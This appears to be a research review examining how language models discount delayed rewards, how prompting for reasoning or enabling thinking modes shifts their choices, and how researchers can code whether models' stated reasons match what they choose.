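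The proposal's weakness is that economists had already discussed uncertainty, opportunity cost and present need for decades, and GPT-4 had presumably learned from some of those discussions. Goli and Singh acknowledge that the role of risk was known. The changes with delay and interest are more specific and so more useful as hypotheses, although the problem with shares makes some of them doubtful.

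In a more recent study, *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, Pandey and Jajoo (2026) tested whether models can supply the reasons people actually have. They showed 94 Indian women three ideas for a sunscreen and asked how likely they were to buy each one, and why. A language model then predicted each woman's reasons from her background, her sunscreen habits and the product description. In 30 difficult cases, it found about 63% of the reasons the women had given, but only 21% of the reasons it proposed were correct. It often repeated the product's selling points, even when the woman had rejected them. For instance, one woman doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect her, but a model might count the natural ingredients in the product's favour.

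This task was harder than the one Goli and Singh have in mind, because the model had to guess what a particular person thought. A researcher drawing up a list of hypotheses would find it useful to have most of the real reasons, and would mainly lose time on the false ones. The repetition of selling points is more worrying. A date 37 months away may similarly lead a model to produce stock remarks about an uncertain future, whether or not people facing that choice think about the uncertainty.

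### Coding which way a reason points

Pandey and Jajoo also show how to record a reason's direction along with its topic. They coded each reason as +1 if it supported buying the product, −1 if it counted against buying it and 0 if the woman didn't use it. Price, for example, got +1 for "worth the price" and −1 for "too expensive". A small language model did the coding and a larger one redid the difficult cases. Neither model's input included how likely the woman had said she was to buy.

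A statistical model based only on the women's backgrounds, their sunscreen habits and the products missed their ratings by an average of 0.86 points on a five-point scale. Adding the coded reasons reduced the average error to 0.63. This shows that reasons coded as positive or negative can be compared with choices, but not that the reasons produced the ratings, since the women wrote them afterward. The same scheme would suit GPT-4's explanations, with +1 for reasons favoring the later option and −1 for reasons favoring the sooner one.

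In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) show how much can go wrong when direction is left out. They gave GPT-5 two answers to a question about a short story, one by a person and one by AI. They asked it to pick out either the human answer or the AI one, then explain how it decided. From 1,920 such choices, they estimated how much each of 12 text features, such as length, typing errors and level of detail, influenced GPT-5. They then compared these estimates with the features mentioned in its explanations.

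When direction didn't count, the match was 0.61 to 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was better than chance. But chance is high on this scale. People scored 0.54 in one version of the task, which was no better than chance. When direction counted, GPT-5 scored only 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. For example, it said it had treated greater detail as a sign of AI, when in its choices it had treated greater detail as a sign of a human. An analysis of topics alone would have missed this error. GPT-5 wrote these explanations after choosing, so the result may not apply to reasons written before a choice.

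A feature's direction does not show how much weight it has in an explanation. Zhao and colleagues gave every feature in an explanation an equal share, so a passing remark counted as much as the main argument. A coder could instead mark which reason the text presents as decisive. A coder could also record whether the text treats each consideration as relevant. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) codes 2,744 explanations by people for whether the writer refers to a factor and, separately, whether the writer accepts it as relevant evidence. An explanation that mentions risk only to call it irrelevant would get the first code but not the second.

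### Can a language model do the coding?

Coding thousands of explanations this way by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use language models and check a sample themselves. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o code each explanation ten times, and a second model then chose the final code. Two of the researchers also coded 10% of the explanations. Their agreement with GPT-4o was 0.83 on whether an explanation mentioned a feature and 0.97 on its direction, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the team revised its instructions on the same sample until agreement was high.

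The broadest recent test is by Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. The three researchers and 13 language models coded the same 100 texts for each of 14 tasks, each taken from a different political science study. On the seven tasks where the researchers agreed most, their average agreement with each other was 0.61, and all the models except the oldest agreed with them at 0.47 to 0.64. On the other seven, the researchers' agreement was 0.28, and the same models reached 0.29 to 0.44. The models also tended to disagree about the same texts that the researchers disagreed about.

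Much of the disagreement seems to come from vague instructions. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for one task to include clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, agreement among the three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved too. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), which codes how sixty models respond to pushy users, also attributes agreement to its codebook rather than to its coders' general competence. For GPT-4's explanations, the rules would have to settle cases such as "prices may rise before the tokens arrive", which could count as uncertainty or as a cost of waiting.

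Results for texts about reasoning and decisions are less encouraging, though they come mostly from weaker models. In *Why This and Not That?* (2026), four small models coded people's reflections on their decisions, and the best reached an agreement of only 0.50 with a human coder. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025) had models and people code transcripts of participants thinking aloud, and every model agreed with the people significantly less than the people agreed with each other. These coders had to draw graphs of the reasoning, which is much harder than answering yes or no about a single category.

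Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with people. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), three models coded 95 explanations of why people preferred one AI advisor to another, with an agreement of 0.96. But two were Claude models, and one of them had written the codebook, so they could easily share the same misreadings.

That study hid each person's choice from the coders, a precaution worth copying. A coder who knows that GPT-4 took the 1,000 tokens may read an ambiguous remark as an argument for taking them. GPT-4 usually announced its choice at the end of the explanation, so researchers would have to remove that part before coding. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026), which compares models' moral reasoning across languages, adds another safeguard by never letting a model code its own responses. Current models could also read GPT-4's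 explanations in the original languages, which would get rid of the chips.

### Grouping whole paragraphs

Researchers who don't know in advance which reasons to look for can group passages by meaning instead of by shared words. In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) did this with notes that eight language models wrote to themselves while working on economic tasks. They split the notes into paragraphs and used another model to convert each paragraph into 3,072 numbers, so that paragraphs with similar meanings got similar numbers. They then compressed these to 20 numbers per paragraph and sorted the paragraphs into 80 clusters. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a short description of each cluster from its ten most typical paragraphs.

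They also adjusted for differences in length, because on one task the wordiest model wrote 6.7 times as many paragraphs as the tersest. They measured each cluster as a share of a model's own output, and the results were similar when they repeated the analysis with equal numbers of paragraphs from every model. Goli and Singh's comparison of languages could use the same check if GPT-4 wrote longer explanations in some languages than in others.

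Clustering paragraphs by topic doesn't show how much weight each topic carried. In one task, models had to work out preferences from feedback and match workers to jobs. For both GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, 73.5% of paragraphs fell in clusters about preferences, but on the hardest version GPT-5 scored 90.5 out of 100 and GPT-4.1 scored 10.9. The better models reasoned in more detail, using longer rankings such as a worker's first, second and third choices.

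Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes the notes faithfully describe the reasoning behind the models' actions. They could partly check this in a pricing task, where Gemini 3 Pro wrote more about changing market conditions than GPT-5 did and also adjusted its prices to them more closely. Goli and Singh's topics would need a similar comparison with GPT-4's choices before anyone could treat them as the reasons for those choices.

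## Experiments that switch reasoning on and off

GPT-4 chose the later reward more often when it wrote out its reasons, but Goli and Singh tested only that model. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* reports a similar comparison for two much smaller models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which have about 4 and 8 billion parameters. When Qwen3-4B reasoned first, it chose the sooner reward over one that was twenty times larger but came a week later. The effect on Qwen3-8B is harder to interpret, partly because of how the researchers measured it.

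### From a questionnaire to indifference points

The researchers started with the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, which Kirby and colleagues had used to compare heroin patients with people who didn't use drugs. All 27 questions offer a smaller amount today or a larger amount later. A typical one, according to *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?*, is $80 today or $85 in 157 days. Another is $31 today or $85 in seven days. The discount rate at which the two options are equally good is

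k = (later reward / sooner reward − 1) / D

where D is the delay in days. This gives about 0.0004 for the first question and 0.25 for the second. The people in Kirby's control group had a k of about 0.013, so a typical one would take the $80 today but would wait a week for the $85. To score a full set of answers, the researcher looks for the k that agrees with as many of them as possible.

Under direct prompting, Qwen3-4B had a k of 0.0025, which was consistent with 89% of its answers. Qwen3-8B had a k of 0.0016, which was consistent with 93%. By this measure, both models were at least five times as patient as the control group.

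The researchers then searched for an indifference point on each question. They kept the sooner reward and the delay fixed and varied the later reward, lowering it when the model chose to wait and raising it when the model did not. They used up to 20 steps to locate the point where the model switched to within a dollar. They capped the later reward at 20 times the sooner one, or $620 for the question about $31. If the model's choice never changed, they recorded no indifference point for that question.

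The models answered only "now" or "later" under direct prompting, but could write up to 200 tokens, including the choice, under chain-of-thought prompting. The prompt also gave them a persona, either a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances or a 36-year-old who had used heroin for about eight years and was in outpatient treatment. The researchers always took the model's most probable next token, so repeating a question would have produced the same answer. They left Qwen3's built-in thinking mode off, so the models did only the reasoning the prompt requested.

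| Model | Persona | Prompting | Questions with an indifference point (of 27) | Mean k | Median k | Highest k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Stable job | Direct | 26 | 0.076 | 0.018 | 0.657 |
| Qwen3-4B | Stable job | Chain-of-thought | 10 | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| Qwen3-4B | Heroin user | Direct | 24 | 0.088 | 0.033 | 1.249 |
| Qwen3-4B | Heroin user | Chain-of-thought | 3 | 0.226 | 0.117 | 0.511 |
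| Qwen3-8B | Stable job | Direct | 8 | 0.084 | 0.057 | 0.222 |
| Qwen3-8B | Stable job | Chain-of-thought | 12 | 0.086 | 0.046 | 0.269 |
| Qwen3-8B | Heroin user | Direct | 9 | 0.039 | 0.002 | 0.252 |
| Qwen3-8B | Heroin user | Chain-of-thought | 13 | 0.051 | 0.012 | 0.238 |

For the persona with a stable job, reasoning cut the number of indifference points from 26 to 10 in Qwen3-4B and raised it from 8 to 12 in Qwen3-8B. The researchers conclude that reasoning made the smaller model more impatient and the larger one more patient. In their transcripts, Qwen3-4B still chose the money today when the later reward had reached its maximum, which supports the claim about that model. The claim about Qwen3-8B depends on why its indifference points were missing.

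### Turning down $620 for $31

The most striking refusal came on the question about $31. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B chose $31 today over $620 in seven days. If it was discounting hyperbolically, this means

31 > 620 / (1 + 7k), so k > 19 / 7 ≈ 2.7 per day

At that rate, $100 tomorrow is worth less than $27 today. Someone with the control group's k of 0.013 would value the $620 at about $568.

When the later reward was $85, the model wrote that money today "provides liquidity" and that the delay might reduce the value of the $85 through "potential inflation or missed opportunities". It also wrote that both payments were guaranteed, so default risk wasn't its reason. The researchers mock the model for citing inflation against the $620, but the transcript they print mentions inflation only against the $85. Even there, inflation doesn't justify taking the $31, since prices would have to rise 2.7-fold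 in a week to cancel the gain from waiting. At $620, the model just repeated that the $31 gave it immediate access to money for "immediate needs or opportunities". Its persona had a stable job and average finances, with no obvious need for $31 that week.

Qwen3-4B gave nearly the same justification on question after question, even when it chose $19 today over $380 in 53 days. The researchers describe this as a memorised financial rule that the model applied where it made no sense, which seems right. Money today is more useful than the same amount later, whatever the amount. But the justification left out how much more useful, and the model never compared that benefit with the extra money it was giving up.

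GPT-4's explanations covered similar topics, but GPT-4 became more willing to wait when it reasoned. Similar stated reasons can therefore accompany a shift toward either sooner or later rewards.

### Why the averages mislead

The mean k for Qwen3-4B with a stable job fell from 0.076 to 0.043 when it reasoned because the mean leaves out questions with no indifference point, not because the model became more patient. The mean covered 26 questions without reasoning but only 10 with it. The 17 questions left out when the model reasoned included offers like the $620, on which it was too impatient for the search to find an indifference point.

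The refusals set a lower limit on k. A model that turns down 20 times the money has a k above 19/D, which is 0.12 even for a delay of 160 days. The highest of the ten values the researchers could measure was 0.110. If they had included each refusal at its lower limit, the mean would have risen with reasoning. The number of refusals is a better summary for this model than the mean or the median.

For Qwen3-8B, even the number of missing indifference points is ambiguous. The researchers interpret a missing point as extreme impatience, but a model that always waits has no indifference point either. In an example they give, Qwen3-8B, playing the heroin user, chose to wait 117 days for $54 when it could have had $54 today.

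Some of Qwen3-8B's missing points under direct prompting were probably of this kind. Its k on the original questionnaire was 0.0016, so it must usually have chosen offers such as $25 in 53 days over $19 today. A model that waits for $25 should also wait for $380. If it does, the search can miss a switch only when the model also waits for $19, which gains it nothing. The rise from 8 to 12 indifference points may therefore mean that reasoning stopped Qwen3-8B from waiting when there was no gain, which would make it slightly less patient. It may instead mean that reasoning stopped the model from refusing to wait even for $380, which would make it more patient. Separate counts of the two kinds of missing point would be needed to settle this. For the persona with a stable job, the mean k rose slightly, from 0.084 to 0.086, and the median fell from 0.057 to 0.046.

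### Two opposite pictures of patience

Qwen3-4B looked much more patient than people on the questionnaire and less patient in the search. Part of the contrast arises because the low k values on the questionnaire came from direct answers, while the refusals at 20 times the money came with reasoning. But a gap remains under direct prompting alone, with a k of 0.0025 on the questionnaire and a median of 0.018 in the search.

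The two methods can disagree even about someone who chooses consistently. Suppose a person ignores the delay and wants 15% extra for waiting. They take $80 today over $85 in 157 days, because that is only 6% extra, but they wait for $25 rather than take $19, and for $85 rather than take $31. These three answers fit any k between 0.0004 and 0.006, so the person looks patient on the questionnaire. In the search, they switch at about $36 on the seven-day question and at $92 on the 157-day question, which gives k values of about 0.021 and 0.001, a difference of a factor of 22.

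If the model's choices imply a roughly fixed premium for waiting, the average over all the questions depends mostly on those with short delays, where even a modest premium implies a very high daily rate. Qwen3-4B's highest value under direct prompting, 0.657, accounts for a third of its mean. We don't know whether the premium was roughly fixed, but plotting it at each indifference point against the delay would be one way to check.

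The questionnaire also can't reveal extremes, because each question offers only one later reward. Of two choosers who refuse $85 in a week, one might accept $90 and the other might refuse even $620, yet both get the same score. The score is the single k that best fits all 27 answers, so a few wild answers have little effect on it.

The search's advantage is that it can expose choices that no reasonable discount rate explains, and reasoning made such choices much more common in Qwen3-4B. This does not make it a better measure of patience overall. It has no human benchmark, since the control group's 0.013 came from the questionnaire.

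### Reasons for one option and a choice of the other

In a few transcripts, the model argued for one option and then chose the other. Playing the heroin user, Qwen3-4B had to choose between $14 today and $280 in 19 days. It wrote that it would prefer the $14 because it could use the money for immediate needs, but its final answer was "later".

When the choice was between $47 today and $924 in 160 days, Qwen3-4B wrote that it would prefer the $47 because having the money now was important for its financial stability and its treatment, and it chose "now". When the later reward was $925, it again wrote that it would prefer the $47, in almost the same words and with no reason to wait, but it chose "later".

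Any chooser who always gives the same answer to the same question must switch at some exact amount, so a reversal over one dollar need not be a sign that the model lacks coherent preferences, though the researchers treat it as one. The reversal also doesn't mean that the extra dollar had much influence on the model's choice. If "now" and "later" were almost equally likely, any small change could have changed the answer, and the end of the explanation also changed slightly, mentioning immediate needs instead of treatment.

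The mismatch between the explanation and the answer is more informative. The answer would have been "now" both times if it had followed only from the stated preference. Something the explanation didn't discuss, such as the size of the later reward, must have mattered too. The mismatch also complicates the study of stated reasons, because a coder who read the explanation without the final word would record a strong case for taking the money today and be wrong about the choice.

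The researchers conclude that the final answer is "partially decoupled" from the reasoning. They don't report how often such contradictions occurred, and both examples come from one small model playing one persona. In the same condition, the model chose the sooner reward on 24 of the 27 questions even when waiting would have paid 20 times as much, which matches what it wrote. So the contradictions show that Qwen3-4B's reasoning didn't always determine its choice, but the reasoning may still have had some influence.

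### A persona in recovery

In Kirby's study, the heroin patients discounted about twice as steeply as the control group, with a k of 0.025. The researchers based the heroin persona on those patients to test whether it would make the models discount more steeply. Under direct prompting it did, raising k on the questionnaire about 1.6-fold in both models, though k stayed far below the values for humans.

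Reasoning shifted Qwen3-4B toward sooner rewards and Qwen3-8B toward later ones. Qwen3-4B almost always took the sooner reward. Offered $20 today or $400 in seven days, it wrote only that it would prefer the $20. Qwen3-8B chose the later option on 22 of the 27 original questions. It wrote that the money would be useful now but that it was trying to build better habits, and that "delaying gratification might help me stay focused on my recovery". It gave a similar reason for waiting 117 days for the same $54, writing that the delay might help with impulse control.

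The prompt probably encouraged this story by mentioning the treatment programme, counselling and medication. But Kirby's patients were in treatment too, and were less willing to wait than other people. The model seems to have written what a patient is supposed to say instead of predicting what patients choose.

Even this story didn't determine every choice. On another question, Qwen3-8B chose $69 today over $1,380 in 91 days, saying both that it might use the money to buy drugs and that it needed the money to avoid relapse. The heroin persona gave it reasons for either choice. If reasoning makes a model rely more on such associations, its effect on patience will depend on which ones the prompt brings up.

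A conversation in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) suggests that models may do something similar without a persona. A model was asked at which question in a list it would switch options, and it answered 5 and gave an explanation. When the user asked how it knew, it replied that it had simulated "a plausible human-like decision pattern" and then explained the reasoning consistent with that choice. This reply is also an after-the-fact explanation, so it can't show how the model chose 5, but it plausibly describes what Qwen3-8B did when playing a recovering patient.

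### Switching built-in thinking on and off

Asking for reasoning in the prompt changes the instructions as well as the amount of text. Models with a built-in thinking mode allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can switch thinking on or off without changing the question. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, did this with the same two Qwen3 models. They also tested two versions of the open model Olmo3-7B, one trained to think and one not, and two Llama models without a thinking mode. They mainly studied how emotions affect decisions, but they also recorded choices without any emotional prompt.

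One set of questions offered $25, $55 or $85 after 7 to 180 days, against a range of smaller amounts today. For example, the model could choose $11 today or $25 in seven days. The researchers asked each question in this set in both orders. A second set combined seven pairs of amounts with six pairs of dates up to six weeks away, and in half of the date pairs the sooner reward was delayed too. Whether thinking was on or off, the prompt told the model to weigh the payoff of waiting against the length of the wait.

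Tak and colleagues summarised the choices with a formula for the probability of waiting:

P(later) = σ(b₀ + b_d × d + b_p × r)

Here d is the extra delay, r is the premium (the percentage by which the later reward exceeds the sooner one), and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The data determine the three b values. The model is equally likely to choose either option when the expression in brackets is zero, so the premium it needs is

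r = −(b₀ + b_d × d) / b_p

On a graph of premium against delay, this is a straight line. It should slope upwards, because a longer wait should require a larger premium. If the sooner reward comes today, the slope is closely related to the discount rate in the questionnaire study. Under hyperbolic discounting, the required premium is then k times the delay, so the line starts at zero and has slope k.

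With thinking on, Qwen3-4B required smaller premiums for longer delays, as if it required 50% extra to wait two weeks but only 30% to wait six months. No positive discount rate can produce this. Qwen3-8B required larger premiums for longer delays both with and without thinking, although it discounted only weakly over short delays. Turning thinking on or off changed the premiums it required, but its choices were sensible even without thinking. Most of the other models, including some with thinking on, didn't show the expected pattern.

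The design may partly explain the odd slopes. In the first set of questions, the researchers cycled through the delays as they raised the sooner amount. If they went through both lists in order, as the example of $11 and seven days suggests, longer delays tended to come with smaller premiums. That would make it harder to separate the effects of delay and premium, especially with a formula that allows only straight lines. But Qwen3-8B was given the same questions and produced a normal result.

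Thinking had a much clearer effect on gambles. Tak and colleagues offered choices such as $20 for certain or a 40% chance of $55, which is worth $22 on average. Without thinking, the models' choices often barely depended on which option was worth more. With thinking on, Qwen3-4B switched sharply to the gamble once its average value exceeded the sure amount. Thinking models also did better on tests of consistency, such as whether a model kept the same preference between two gambles after the same third outcome was added to both.

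So the model whose choices became orderly for gambles still showed a backwards pattern for delays. A likely reason is that the average value of a gamble can be calculated from the numbers in the question, while the value of a delayed reward also depends on a discount rate that the question leaves out. More reasoning can improve the arithmetic without supplying that rate.

### Requests for explanations in risky choices

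Two wider studies, neither of which includes delayed rewards, help show whether the mixed results are specific to such rewards. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models choices between gambles. They asked for the choice alone, with a one-sentence explanation, or with a mathematical explanation, and ran each version ten times. They then measured how closely each model's choices matched those of a hypothetical agent that always maximises its average payoff.

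The leading reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, behaved much like this agent, with correlations of 0.86 to 1. The leading conversational models, which are not trained in long reasoning, had a correlation below 0.5. Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most conversational models closer to the agent, but asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them back. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved away from the agent with either kind of explanation.

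Four of the seven reasoning models were insensitive to explanations, although the abstract describes reasoning models in general this way. Gemini 2.5 Pro shifted in the same way as the conversational models, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo3-32B-Think changed considerably when they had to give a mathematical explanation.

Unsurprisingly, asking for an explanation makes less difference to models that already reason before they answer. These models still reasoned in the condition without an explanation, so that condition can't show how they would choose without reasoning. Ge and colleagues also didn't separate explanations written before the choice from those written after it.

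The comparison between gambles and delays is also limited because, with delayed rewards, there is no obvious point towards which good reasoning should move every model. For gambles, Ge and colleagues could describe a shift as a move towards or away from maximising the average payoff. The nearest equivalent for delayed rewards would be always waiting for the larger amount, but hardly anyone would call it rational to wait three years for an extra dollar.

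### Longer reasoning

Researchers can also vary how much reasoning a model does. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested whether more reasoning reduces six well-known biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself. The study sent 12,350 requests to seven models from four families, using 30 short workplace scenarios, each in a neutral version and a version with something irrelevant added. If the addition moved the average answer by two points on an 11-point scale, the bias score was 0.2 (2/10) when the shift was in the direction in which people move, and -0.2 when it was in the other direction.

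Kraishan requested limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens of reasoning and recorded how many tokens the models actually used. The two often had little to do with each other:

| Requested limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 (thinking) | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
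| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

GPT-5.1 reasoned for about the same length at every limit above zero, and the last two models reasoned even when the limit was zero. A study of delayed rewards that reported only the requested limits could therefore appear to compare short and long reasoning when the model had reasoned for about the same length each time.

Within the range the models covered, more reasoning did not reliably reduce any model's bias. In all four families, reasoning models were slightly more biased than their counterparts without reasoning, by 0.031 on average, but this difference could easily be due to chance. With only five scenarios for each bias, the study could have missed modest effects. Kraishan could compare the same model with and without reasoning for Claude and GPT-5.1, and in both, reasoning moved the scores slightly further from the human direction. The models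 already leaned the opposite way from people on most of the biases, so this made them less like people but not less biased.

A more specific instruction seemed to help a little. Asking the models to restate the numbers in the question before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, but the average reduction was only 0.015 and not quite statistically significant. For delayed rewards, a similar instruction could ask a model to calculate the yearly return before choosing. If Qwen3-4B had first written that getting $620 instead of $31 was a gain of 1,900% in a week, it might have been less likely to repeat its sentence about immediate needs.

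### No common direction

The direction of reasoning's effect varies between models. Reasoning shifted GPT-4's choices towards later rewards and Qwen3-4B's towards sooner ones. For Qwen3-8B with a stable job, the direction is unclear.

Differences in the questions may explain some of the contrast between GPT-4 and Qwen3-4B. The questionnaire always offers money today, and Qwen3-4B's reasons were mostly about having it immediately. Goli and Singh never offered GPT-4 an immediate reward, so it couldn't use that argument in the same form. Moving both dates on the questionnaire back by a month would show whether Qwen3-4B's refusals depend on the word "today".

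The questions can't be the whole explanation, because the two Qwen3 models chose differently when they reasoned as the same heroin user about the same 27 offers. Qwen3-4B almost never waited, even for 20 times the money, while Qwen3-8B usually waited for the original amounts.

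## Time preferences measured across many models

The experiments that compared choices about delayed rewards with and without reasoning covered only GPT-4 and a few small models. Other researchers have measured patience in many more models, some much more recent. But they either asked for reasons in every question or asked for them after the choice, so their results are better evidence of how models choose than of how reasoning affects the choice.

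Fish and colleagues ran the most detailed of these surveys, and also clustered the notes that models wrote to themselves. They tested the patience of 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. Most had discount rates of 4% to 8% a year, whereas Goli and Singh's estimates for GPT-4 were above 100%.

### One hundred dollars now or more later

Each model chose, on behalf of a user, between $100 "right now" and a larger amount after one month, six months, one year or five years. The prompt always asked the model to give its reasoning. The later amount rose in small steps, from $100.10 to $105 for one month, $100.50 to $115 for six months, $101 to $120 for one year and $111 to $250 for five years. Fish and colleagues presented each of the 240 resulting offers to every model 20 times, swapping the order of the options in half of the repetitions, for a total of 4,800 queries per model.

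They reduced these choices to three scores. The first is the implied interest rate, which is the yearly rate r that best fits all the choices. A chooser with a fixed r finds $100 now and X dollars in T years equally good when

X = 100 × e^(rT)

At 5%, the indifference points are $100.42 after one month, $102.53 after six months, $105.13 after a year and $128.40 after five years.

The second score, reliability, measures how far a model's choices depart from those of the best-fitting consistent chooser:

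reliability = 1 − average |actual share of later choices − predicted share|

The predicted share is 0 below the indifference point and 1 above it. If a model never waits a year for $104, waits half the time for $105 and always waits for $106, the best fit is a rate of about 4.9%, and the reliability at that delay is 0.97. A model that chose at random would score 0.5. Because the order of the options is swapped, a model that always picked the first one listed would also score 0.5. A model could still score 0.8 if it followed the order in 40% of its answers and applied a fixed rate in the rest.

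The third score, competence, is the share of questions the model answered correctly in a separate run, where the prompt stated the interest rate the user wanted it to apply. The rates ran from 1% to 20%, and for each one the model was given the two offers just below the indifference point and the two just above it. At 5% and one month, for example, the correct answers were to refuse $100.40 and accept $100.50.

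### How the 16 models chose

| Model | Implied rate | Reliability | Competence | Rate at one month | Rate at one year | Rate at five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 0.95 | 1.00 | 4.4% | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| o4-mini | 3.9% | 0.94 | 1.00 | 3.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 0.94 | 0.97 | 5.8% | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.9% | 0.90 | 0.94 | 4.8% | 5.2% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 5.4% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
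| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 0.95 | 1.00 | 5.8% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 0.95 | 1.00 | 6.8% | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 5.5% | 0.82 | 0.98 | 6.6% | 4.4% | 6.9% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 5.9% | 0.88 | 0.97 | 8.4% | 6.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 0.87 | 0.98 | 12.7% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.8% | 0.91 | 0.99 | 6.6% | 5.7% | 9.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.9% | 0.87 | 0.98 | 12.1% | 6.1% | 8.3% |
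| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.4% | 0.75 | not tested | 12.4% | 7.3% | 5.6% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 7.5% | 0.88 | 0.99 | 8.4% | 5.8% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 0.84 | 1.00 | 24.8% | 12.0% | 9.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 0.80 | 0.97 | 12.2% | 9.9% | 12.6% |

The competence scores show that these models could do the arithmetic, since they applied a rate almost without error when the prompt supplied one. The differences in the first column therefore mostly reflect which rate each model used when the prompt didn't supply one.

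For most of the models, that rate was close to what safe US investments paid at the time. These models may have been estimating what the user could earn on $100, an opportunity cost, without treating delay as bad in itself. One could test this by telling a model that savings accounts pay 1%, or 10%, and checking whether its indifference points move to match.

Newer models tended to be more reliable, but they weren't steadily more patient. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, one of the two newest models tested, required about twice as much interest as Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose the later reward. All the major companies have since released more advanced models.

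In 9 of the 16 models, the implied rate was highest for the one-month wait. Fish and colleagues suggest that the models may have allowed for a fixed cost of waiting, such as the trouble of keeping track of a payment. A chooser who discounts at 5% a year but also wants an extra dollar for the bother would need $101.42 in a month to match $100 now, which implies an annual rate of 17%, or $129.40 in five years, which implies 5.2%. GPT-4o's rates roughly follow this pattern. Hyperbolic discounting would also produce falling rates, and the data don't show which explanation is right. Either way, the pattern counts as inconsistency in the reliability score, which is based on fitting one rate to all four delays. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored at least 0.89 at each delay but only 0.84 overall.

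Fish and colleagues print one full explanation for this test, and it comes from the same model. In 1 of 20 runs, the model took $100 now over $105 in a month. It wrote that the user might need the cash for an emergency, that the payer might default or the user forget to claim the money, and that $5 wasn't worth the "mental load" of waiting for a payment. It also noted that 5% a month is a very high yearly rate. Goli and Singh found much the same topics in GPT-4's explanations. But these considerations applied equally in the other 19 runs, when the model took the $105, so they can't explain why this run differed unless the model considered them only this time.

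To check whether small changes in wording affected the results, Fish and colleagues reran one delay on six models, adding a line with the user's name. They used 36 names that Americans associate with Black or white men or women. Differences between models accounted for 97.9% of the variation in the implied rate. The name had no significant effect except in Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which averaged 13.0% for women's names and 12.3% for men's. With 12 comparisons (race and gender in six models), there is a 46% chance of at least one significant result by luck if the comparisons are independent, so this difference may mean little. A name also has very little relevance to the choice, so the check doesn't show that the rates would stay the same with a different role, a different range of offers or a prompt that didn't ask for reasons.

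### What a request for reasons in every query leaves open

Every query asked for reasons, so the test can't show how the models would have chosen without giving them. The closest comparison is between models that reasoned before answering and models that didn't. The OpenAI reasoning models and the three newer Gemini models reasoned first, and their median implied rate was 4.9%. The other ten models had a median of about 6.8%. They included the newer Claude models, whose thinking mode Fish and colleagues left off. But the models also differ in age, maker and training. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o4-mini within days of each other, and their rates were 4.1% and 3.9%, though only o4-mini is a reasoning model. Both also had to write reasons in their answers, so even this pair doesn't compare reasoning with no reasoning. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) compared prompting methods in *LLM economicus?*, but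 their chain-of-thought test concerned risk aversion.

The prompt also didn't specify whether the model should give its reasons before or after its choice, though the wording "explain why you settled on this choice" suggests after. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's explanation for taking the $100 states the choice in its first sentence. That model had already done hidden reasoning before writing its visible answer, so something other than the visible text could have shaped the decision. If a Claude model with thinking switched off had opened the same way, it would have chosen before writing any reasons. Sorting the answers by whether the choice or the reasons came first would show how often models stated the choice first.

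### Explanations that come after the choice

In other surveys, the researchers fixed the order of the choice and the explanation. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put 16 classic questions from psychology and economics to 12 models from 2022 to 2024. For each question, the model had to give its choice, its confidence, an explanation of under 50 words, and whether its reasoning was more intuitive or more analytical, in that order. None of these older models reasoned before answering, so the explanation could not have influenced the choice.

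In one question about delay, the model chose between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, and then between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. People often take the $100 today but wait the extra day when both payments are a month away, as hyperbolic discounting predicts. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro showed this pattern in all 100 runs and Llama 3 70B in 93, while GPT-4 never did. The results are so uniform that the models may have recognised a textbook example and given the standard answer.

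Even here, choice and reasons aren't completely separate. The model answered both parts in one response, so it had already explained its first choice when it made the second. If it had just written that immediate money is more certain, this could have affected its choice when neither payment was immediate. Asking the two parts in separate queries would remove the problem.

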